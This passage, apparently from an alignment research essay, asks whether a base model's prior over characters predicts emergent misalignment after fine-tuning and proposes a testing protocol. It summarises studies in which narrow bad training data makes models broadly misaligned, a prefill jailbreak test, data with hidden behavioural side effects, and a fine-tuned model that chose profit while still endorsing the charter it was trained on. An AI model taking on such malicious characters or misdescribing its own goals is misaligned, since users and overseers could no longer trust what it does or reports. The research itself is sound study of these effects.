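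Both rates come from fine-tuned models, so the equation cannot be used to predict whether a model will learn the trait, or which of several characters will produce it. A forecast from a prior would have to predict both rates before any training. The Persona Hierarchy Model of Zhao and colleagues uses a measurement made before training, but it is a distance between prompts.

The shared line might still be evidence about priors. Suppose two models both give unsafe medical advice 60% of the time, one because an ignorant character has replaced the expert and the other because a malicious one has. Their rates of unsafe advice about cooking or cybersecurity should differ, so the models should fall on different lines. Since models from several developers fall on roughly the same line, either their priors over bad characters are similar or those priors have little influence on how far the behaviour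 spreads. OLMo-3-7B was the one clear exception. After training on bad advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. It would be worth checking whether its base model also has an unusual prior.

### Comparing base models with their trained versions

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with trained versions of them. They told each model something about the speaker, such as a high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how much this changed the log odds between two answers. They repeated this for 57 attributes, then tested how well the effects in each base model predicted those in its trained version.

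The simplest prediction multiplies every effect in the base model by the same number. If high risk tolerance raises the log odds of an adventurous choice by 0.5 in the base model and the multiplier is 2, it should raise them by 1.0 in the trained model. Zhou and colleagues scored predictions by the share of the squared effects they captured, so predicting no effect scores zero. A single multiplier scored between 0.62 and 0.79 across the seven pairs. Taking the effects directly from a different trained model had a median score of only 0.47. A model's own base version therefore helps predict how it will behave after training.

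However, training did not strengthen every effect equally. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning amplified the effects in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender shrank in all three types of task. Fitting a separate multiplier for each combination improved predictions for new questions in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. But when Zhou and colleagues took these multipliers from one pair of models and adjusted only their overall size for another, the predictions were worse than with a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt could also make previously fitted multipliers less useful.

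Zhou and colleagues' prompts state what the speaker is like, so their results measure $P(\text{reply} \mid \text{character}, \text{frame})$ in the mixture equation, not how probable each character is, $P(\text{character} \mid \text{frame})$. The results still matter for a forecast, because researchers need to know how each character will answer the test questions after training. The average size of the effects changed by a factor of between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair, so a forecast that assumed each character would keep answering as it did in the base model could be far off, even with a perfect prior. Zhou and colleagues fitted the multipliers using answers from the trained models, so the multipliers were not available before training.

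Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, seems to change the effects less than the first stage of fine-tuning does. Zhou and colleagues could separate the two stages in three model families. For the first stage, multiplying the effects by a single number left an error 63% to 97% as large as that from predicting no change, compared with only 22% to 31% for preference training. It may therefore be easier to forecast the results of preference training from a model that has already had some fine-tuning than to forecast the results of all post-training from a base model. Smaller changes may also just be easier to describe with one number, although in OLMo-3 the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts.

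Zhang and colleagues came closer to comparing a measured prior with emergent misalignment. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each test question from a pretrained model, and did the same with versions of its instruct model that they had fine-tuned on narrow bad data. A judge model scored the answers for harmlessness. Questions that drew more harmful answers from the pretrained model also tended to draw more harmful answers from the fine-tuned models. The average correlation was about 0.3 on both 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful behaviour, so the pretrained scores account for about 9% of the variation between questions in the fine-tuned models' scores.

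Some of that correlation may have nothing to do with characters. Questions that invite dangerous answers will probably get more of them from any model. A stage of post-training also came between the two measurements, since the narrow fine-tuning started from the instruct model. Zhang and colleagues mention that narrow fine-tuning may partly erase this earlier safety training, allowing behaviour from pretraining to return. That could produce the same correlation even if fine-tuning didn't select a malicious character. Internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning accounted for more of the variation in the later scores, between 20% and 50%.

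### Examples in a prompt and examples in fine-tuning

If fine-tuning is conditioning, examples should have much the same effect in a prompt as in the training data. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this by giving models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, using new datasets designed to measure generalisation. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, though fine-tuning did better in some cases than earlier work had suggested. Fine-tuning worked better when its data also included inferences that a model had drawn from its prompt.

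Their datasets were not about characters, so a character might carry over better than a set of facts. *InterviewSim* (2026) gives some support for this. It used interview answers to make Qwen3-8B imitate 100 people, either by putting 100 answers in the prompt or by fine-tuning a separate version of the model for each person on about 1,375 of their answers. Fine-tuning raised the similarity to the person's personality from 74.8% to 77.8%, but it also raised the share of answers that contradicted the interviews from 13.8% to 16.6%. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned the person's manner better than the facts of their life.

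This comparison is informative about characters but not very fair to prompting, since the fine-tuned models had almost 14 times as many answers to learn from. It also measures how well a model imitates a person it was shown, whereas emergent misalignment depends on what a model infers from narrow examples. A useful test of the conditioning view would use the same insecure code for prompting and fine-tuning, then ask the same unrelated questions in each case.

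There is good evidence that prompting alone behaves roughly like conditioning. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived an equation for how a model's predictions improve with the number of examples in the prompt, which includes a term for the prior probability of each task. The equation also predicted when enough examples would bring back behaviour that post-training had suppressed. This suggests a way to estimate a prior indirectly, by counting how many examples it takes for the model to adopt a character. But these estimates, like the curves that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona prompts, come from prompting, so researchers would still have to check them against fine-tuning.

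Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied both prompting and fine-tuning on checkpoints from the same pretraining runs in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, although with different examples. In one prompting test, they gave the model 90 to 102 facts about a historical figure, each too ordinary to identify the person, such as the name of Hitler's dog. From two trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B identified Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy when answering follow-up questions as Hitler, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

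The effects of fine-tuning were just as unstable. Training on the same insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely, even though the checkpoints came from a single run on randomly shuffled data and did about equally well on ordinary benchmarks. Wen and colleagues averaged their results over four random seeds, so the differences are probably not just noise in the fine-tuning. They did not measure the probability of any malicious character at each checkpoint. If those probabilities were steady while the outcomes changed direction, the prior could not have determined the outcomes. If the probabilities also fluctuated, the PSM might explain the results, but a prior measured at one checkpoint would be a poor guide to the next.

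Prompting tests helped predict the effects of later training. Wen and colleagues used them to pick one checkpoint that generalised well and another that generalised badly, then gave both the same general post-training. They attacked the resulting models by starting the Assistant's reply with words that complied with a harmful request. The model from the better checkpoint resisted 53% of the time, and the model from the worse one 21%. The worse checkpoint came only 0.4 trillion tokens later in training.

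## A test that could count against the account

If examples in a prompt affect a model in much the same way as examples in fine-tuning, prompting a base model should predict how fine-tuning will turn out. In *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk propose testing this. A commenter on the PSM post proposed something different, using invented characters whose frequency the researcher controls. Combining both proposals with a measured prior would give a forecast that could prove wrong.

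### The in-context proposal

Training examples usually permit several generalisations, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of them. The researchers suggest testing whether a base model's inductive bias when it learns from a prompt predicts its bias in fine-tuning, and where the two differ. They believe this link explains many cases in which training changes behaviour outside the training domain. They mention positive preliminary results from toy models but give no figures. According to *A Case for Model Persona Research*, a companion post, the center hopes to use personas to steer this kind of generalisation.

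In *training model to predict its own generalization*, which describes an attempt to predict the effects of fine-tuning, Tianyi Qiu considers prompting a poor substitute for fine-tuning outside the training domain. In one example, the training answers used the former German names of Polish cities, such as Danzig. The fine-tuned model then named Poland when asked which country suffers most from aggression, and Germany when asked which is too aggressive. The original model, with training examples in its prompt, named Ukraine and Russia. This was a chat model, so the example doesn't settle what a base model would do.

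Qiu also writes that emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not after prompting. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that it can appear after prompting, depending on how the prompt frames the harmful examples. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* finds that prompting imposes stronger priors from pretraining than fine-tuning does, so a forecast based on prompting might systematically favour common characters too much.

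### John and Sam

The commenter imagined training a model on documents about an AI assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. If developers then train the model to like the beach, it should also become more likely to say that it likes football. But the documents could also describe Sam, who likes the beach too but prefers basketball and Dutch Golden Age art. The commenter asked how many more documents about John than about Sam it would take for the model to reliably like football, and whether the order of the documents would matter.

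In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test with one set of values per model. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents that attributed a taste for certain cheeses to a belief in affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed it to pro-American values. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The results held over four training seeds, but the experiment did not test which explanation a model would favour if it were trained on both.

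*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models choose which ship to send on a trading run. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All were then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

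These experiments show that added documents can determine which of two explanations of the same data a model favours. A test of the character prior would also need to measure the characters' probabilities before fine-tuning, because the number of documents about a character is not the same as the character's probability.

### A combined protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis of these proposals and the methods described earlier, not a published design.

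1. Choose an open base model, a plain-text dialogue frame, a list of candidate characters, a judge model and a set of test questions. Publish them all.
2. Sample speakers in that frame and publish each character's share, with its uncertainty.
3. Write training data that two of the characters explain equally well, and check that they do.
4. Publish a forecast for the test questions, along with the forecasts of rival methods.
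5. Fine-tune the model with several random seeds and several strengths of training.
6. Have the judge score the answers to untrained questions without knowing which model wrote them.
7. Repeat all this for many pairs of characters, including some whose priors the researchers have changed by adding documents.

The shared trait must be unusual. Suppose John makes up 4% of the sampled speakers, Sam 1% and other people 95%. If a third of the others always praise the beach and the rest never do, training on praise of the beach leaves John and Sam with a combined share of only 14%. With an invented beach that only one in 1,000 of the others would praise, their combined share is 98%. The forecast also needs a category for answers that match neither character.

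Model size also matters. Baines and colleagues found that their documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters, whatever the dose, and Qiu could not reproduce several surprising effects of fine-tuning in models of up to 14 billion. But small models can still show such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to search for ordinary-looking training data that changes behaviour outside its subject. They found 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours. Many also worked on larger models and on models from other families.

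The test should vary the strength of training. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses very simple networks and identifies three limiting regimes, only one of which depends on pretraining. In toy models, Arora and colleagues found that a small amount of post-training strongly changed the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of each task, as expected from reweighting. The strict claim should therefore be most accurate after light training. Researchers can compare runs in which the model shows the trained behaviour equally often, since *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* shows that weaker learning alone reduces how much the behaviour spreads to other subjects.

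The test also needs a control run on unrelated data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and even those answers made the models broadly misaligned, though less so than the most downvoted answers did. Without a control, researchers could mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for the selection of a character.

### Checking that two characters fit equally well

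Baines and colleagues showed how strict this check must be. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive to the one in the documents. The charter model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%.

The paper presents this as a weakness of adding documents, and it is one for a developer who wants reliable values. But strict conditioning also predicts a reversal. If a profit-seeker would make a conflicting choice 90% of the time and a charter-follower 10% of the time, each independent example of that choice multiplies the odds in favour of the profit-seeker by nine, and a handful would outweigh almost any prior. The experiment therefore doesn't count against selection. If anything, the 46% is a smaller change than the formula implies.

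Tiny differences in how likely the ambiguous replies are under each character also matter. If each of the 8,192 replies had a log-probability 0.001 higher under Sam than under John, the odds of Sam over John would rise by a factor of about 3,600.

To check the fit, researchers can place a saved sample of John's conversation before the training examples, compute the probability of the whole sequence of replies, and do the same for Sam, using several samples of each character. If the total difference in log-probability ranges from −3 to +3 across these samples, the evidence could favour either character by a factor of 20, and the data are unsuitable. A small, consistent difference is less of a problem, because the forecast can include it. If the data favour Sam by a factor of two, a prior of 4 to 1 for John becomes a forecast of 2 to 1, or 67%.

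Using fewer examples makes the check easier. If the characters are invented, researchers can also use the same sentences to describe the trait both characters share, changing only the name.

### Scoring the forecast

Suppose the measured prior, counting only John and Sam, is 0.8 for John and 0.2 for Sam, and the training data fit both equally well. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that John always gives one answer to each test question and Sam always gives another. We would then forecast that 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers will match John's, but in this example 75% do.

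Log loss scores a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the forecast gives John a probability $p$ and a fraction $q$ of the answers match him, the average is

$$L = -\left[q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

Here the score is $-(0.75 \ln 0.8 + 0.25 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.57$. An even guess scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ whatever the answers are. The prior beats it as long as more than about 66% of the answers match John. If only half did, the prior would score 0.92, much worse than an even guess. The table adds invented forecasts from other methods.

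| Forecast | Probability given to John | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured prior | 0.80 | 0.570 |
| Even guess | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Chat model that reads the training data | 0.90 | 0.655 |
| Similarity to the current model | 0.60 | 0.612 |
| Prompting with the same examples | 0.70 | 0.568 |

A forecast of exactly 0.75 would get the best possible score, 0.562. The prior scores clearly better than the even guess but almost the same as prompting, so one pair of characters isn't enough to show whether the prior or prompting is the better method.

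The average also hides differences between seeds. Suppose three of four fine-tuned models always answer like John and the fourth always answers like Sam. The overall rate is still 75% and the log loss still 0.57, but each model has settled on one character, whereas strict conditioning predicts a mixture of about 80% John and 20% Sam within each model. Four runs would be too few to estimate the odds of each outcome well, since a fair coin gives three or more heads in four tosses 31% of the time. Researchers should therefore publish the result for every seed.

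With many pairs of characters, they can fit a line through the results:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For data that fit both characters equally well, strict conditioning predicts $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If $b$ is close to zero, the prior has no influence. If $b$ is well above one, training exaggerates the lead of the more common character, as in the earlier calculation with equally near characters.

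### Rival forecasts

Beating random guessing would show only that the prior contains some information. A chat model that reads the training data and predicts the result is harder to beat. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers and a leading chat model to predict which behaviour each of 64 datasets would cause. Random guessing would be right half the time; the researchers were right in 63% of trials and the chat model in 86%. A measured prior that did worse than the chat model would have little practical use, even if the theory behind it were correct.

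Chat models do much worse on some data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used training sets that gave a model a liking for pandas or Ronald Reagan without mentioning either, and GPT-4o detected nothing. The John and Sam case would also favour the prior unfairly, because a chat model that sees only the balanced training data cannot know which character is more common. The chat model should see the added documents too, and the test should include natural pairs that it already knows a good deal about, such as an ignorant adviser and a malicious one.

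Rival explanations based on similarity do not assume a character prior. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between prompts, and Li and colleagues measured the distance between test questions and training data. Wang and colleagues took the model before fine-tuning, averaged its internal activity over the training examples, and added this average to its activity while it answered the test questions. For Qwen3-14B, this method predicted that the rate of choosing pandas would rise from 13% to 26%, and after fine-tuning it was 30%. But the method predicted 22% for Reagan, when the actual rate was 98%, and a rise for New York City, when the rate fell from 76% to 3%. Wang and colleagues also chose the best result from a range of strengths for the added activity. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to fix that strength beforehand and use separate pairs of characters to learn how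 to convert similarity into a probability.

In the rival method based on prompting, researchers put the fine-tuning examples in the base model's prompt and then ask the test questions. They must fix the layout and number of examples in advance, because the prompt's framing can determine whether emergent misalignment appears. They could also try Qiu's method, which trains a model to predict from a prompt how it would answer after fine-tuning. This method predicted the harmfulness of answers well with a 4-billion-parameter model but not with a half-billion-parameter one.

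Qiu's experiments also included a control that ignored the training data and predicted each answer from how other fine-tuned models answered the same question. Its predictions were almost perfect for the smaller model, so the choice of training data had hardly affected the answers. If the same control predicts answers as well as the measured prior does, the test questions are flawed.

### What each result would count against

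The strict claim that fine-tuning is conditioning doesn't depend on the claim that sampling speakers measures the right probabilities, and prompting helps to test the two separately. If the examples fit John and Sam equally well, putting those examples in a prompt should leave the ratio of John's probability to Sam's unchanged, and so should fine-tuning on them. The percentages in the table are invented and show John's share. Each result would have to hold across many pairs of characters and many seeds.

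| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Sampling and prompting both give 80%, but fine-tuning gives 30% | The strict claim |
| Two training methods teach the shared trait equally well but give different mixtures | The strict claim, for at least one of the methods |
| The model learns the shared trait but matches neither character, although the forecast gave this 2% | The strict claim, if the sampled shares were accurate |
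| Prompting and fine-tuning both give 30%, but sampling gave 80% | Only the claim that sampling measures the right prior |
| The model does not learn the shared trait, or most answers are incoherent | Neither claim |
| The measured prior is close to even, or its uncertainty covers all the rival forecasts | Neither claim |

Prompting is an imperfect test because it may exaggerate the pretraining prior, as the comparison of learning dynamics suggests. If it does, its results could match neither those from sampling nor those from fine-tuning, and researchers could not tell which claim was wrong. They could check the measurement separately, using a small model trained on text from several authors in known proportions.

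A model may match neither character because fine-tuning has damaged its ability to play any character well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can cause this damage as well as change which character a model favours. It found that fine-tuned models gave less nuanced answers to questionnaires when playing different roles. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the PSM does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be, so researchers have to estimate the rate of unmatched answers themselves. They could check for damage by asking the fine-tuned model to play John and then Sam. If it can no longer play either, the training was too destructive for the experiment to test selection.

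A failure of the strict claim would not refute the PSM, since Marks and colleagues already consider that claim somewhat too strong. Defenders of a looser version would need to say how loose it is, for example by predicting that $b$ will lie between 0.5 and 2 after light fine-tuning. A value near zero would then count against them too. They could still hold that the Assistant comes from some character in pretraining, but they would have to give up the idea that the base model's probabilities help predict which one.

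### Redefining the character afterwards

Suppose the fine-tuned model likes football and Dutch painting. A defender of the account could say that training selected a third character who likes both. Ten yes-or-no traits allow 1,024 combinations, so any result will match some character. The published list prevents this if it also states how many of a character's answers a model must give to count as a match. A defender can still propose the third character as a new hypothesis, but should test it on new fine-tuning runs.

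Selection also predicts that traits will occur together. Suppose 80% of the model's answers about sport match John's, and so do 80% of its answers about art. If the model is choosing between two consistent characters, asking both questions in one conversation should produce John's two answers 80% of the time, Sam's two answers 20% of the time, and almost no mixtures. If training shifted each preference separately, John's pair would appear 64% of the time, Sam's 4%, and a mixture 32%. Scoring each question on its own would not reveal this difference.

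The questions should require the model to make choices rather than describe itself. After Baines and colleagues added the 2% of conflicting examples, the charter model mostly chose profit but discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking it which kind of dispatcher it was would therefore have given the wrong answer.

### Changing the prior with documents

Even if measured priors predicted the results for many pairs of characters, they might not be the cause, because common characters may also be the ones that gradient descent reaches most easily. To test whether the prior itself matters, researchers can change it and keep the fine-tuning the same.

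In the example, researchers would start again from the same base model and add more documents about Sam until the measured prior was 0.2 for John and 0.8 for Sam. This divides John's odds by 16, so if 75% of the answers originally matched John, about 16% should match him now. To allow for any existing preference for football, they would repeat the experiment with the two characters' sports and tastes in art swapped, as Story Imprinting did with bees and crows.

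Researchers would have to measure the prior after adding the documents instead of inferring it from how many were added. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied what makes a model accept invented facts from synthetic documents. Stating the facts directly and consistently mattered more than making the documents realistic, and the apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. Four hundred vague documents about John might therefore raise his probability less than a hundred direct ones.

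Adding documents about Sam to raise his prior probably also makes him easier to reach, so either change could explain a successful result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by producing the same measured prior in different ways, for example with many vague documents or a few direct ones, or with John's documents before Sam's in one model and after them in another. If only the prior matters, models with the same measured prior should give the same results after fine-tuning. If the order of the documents changes those results while the measured prior stays at 0.8, fine-tuning depends on something that sampling did not measure.
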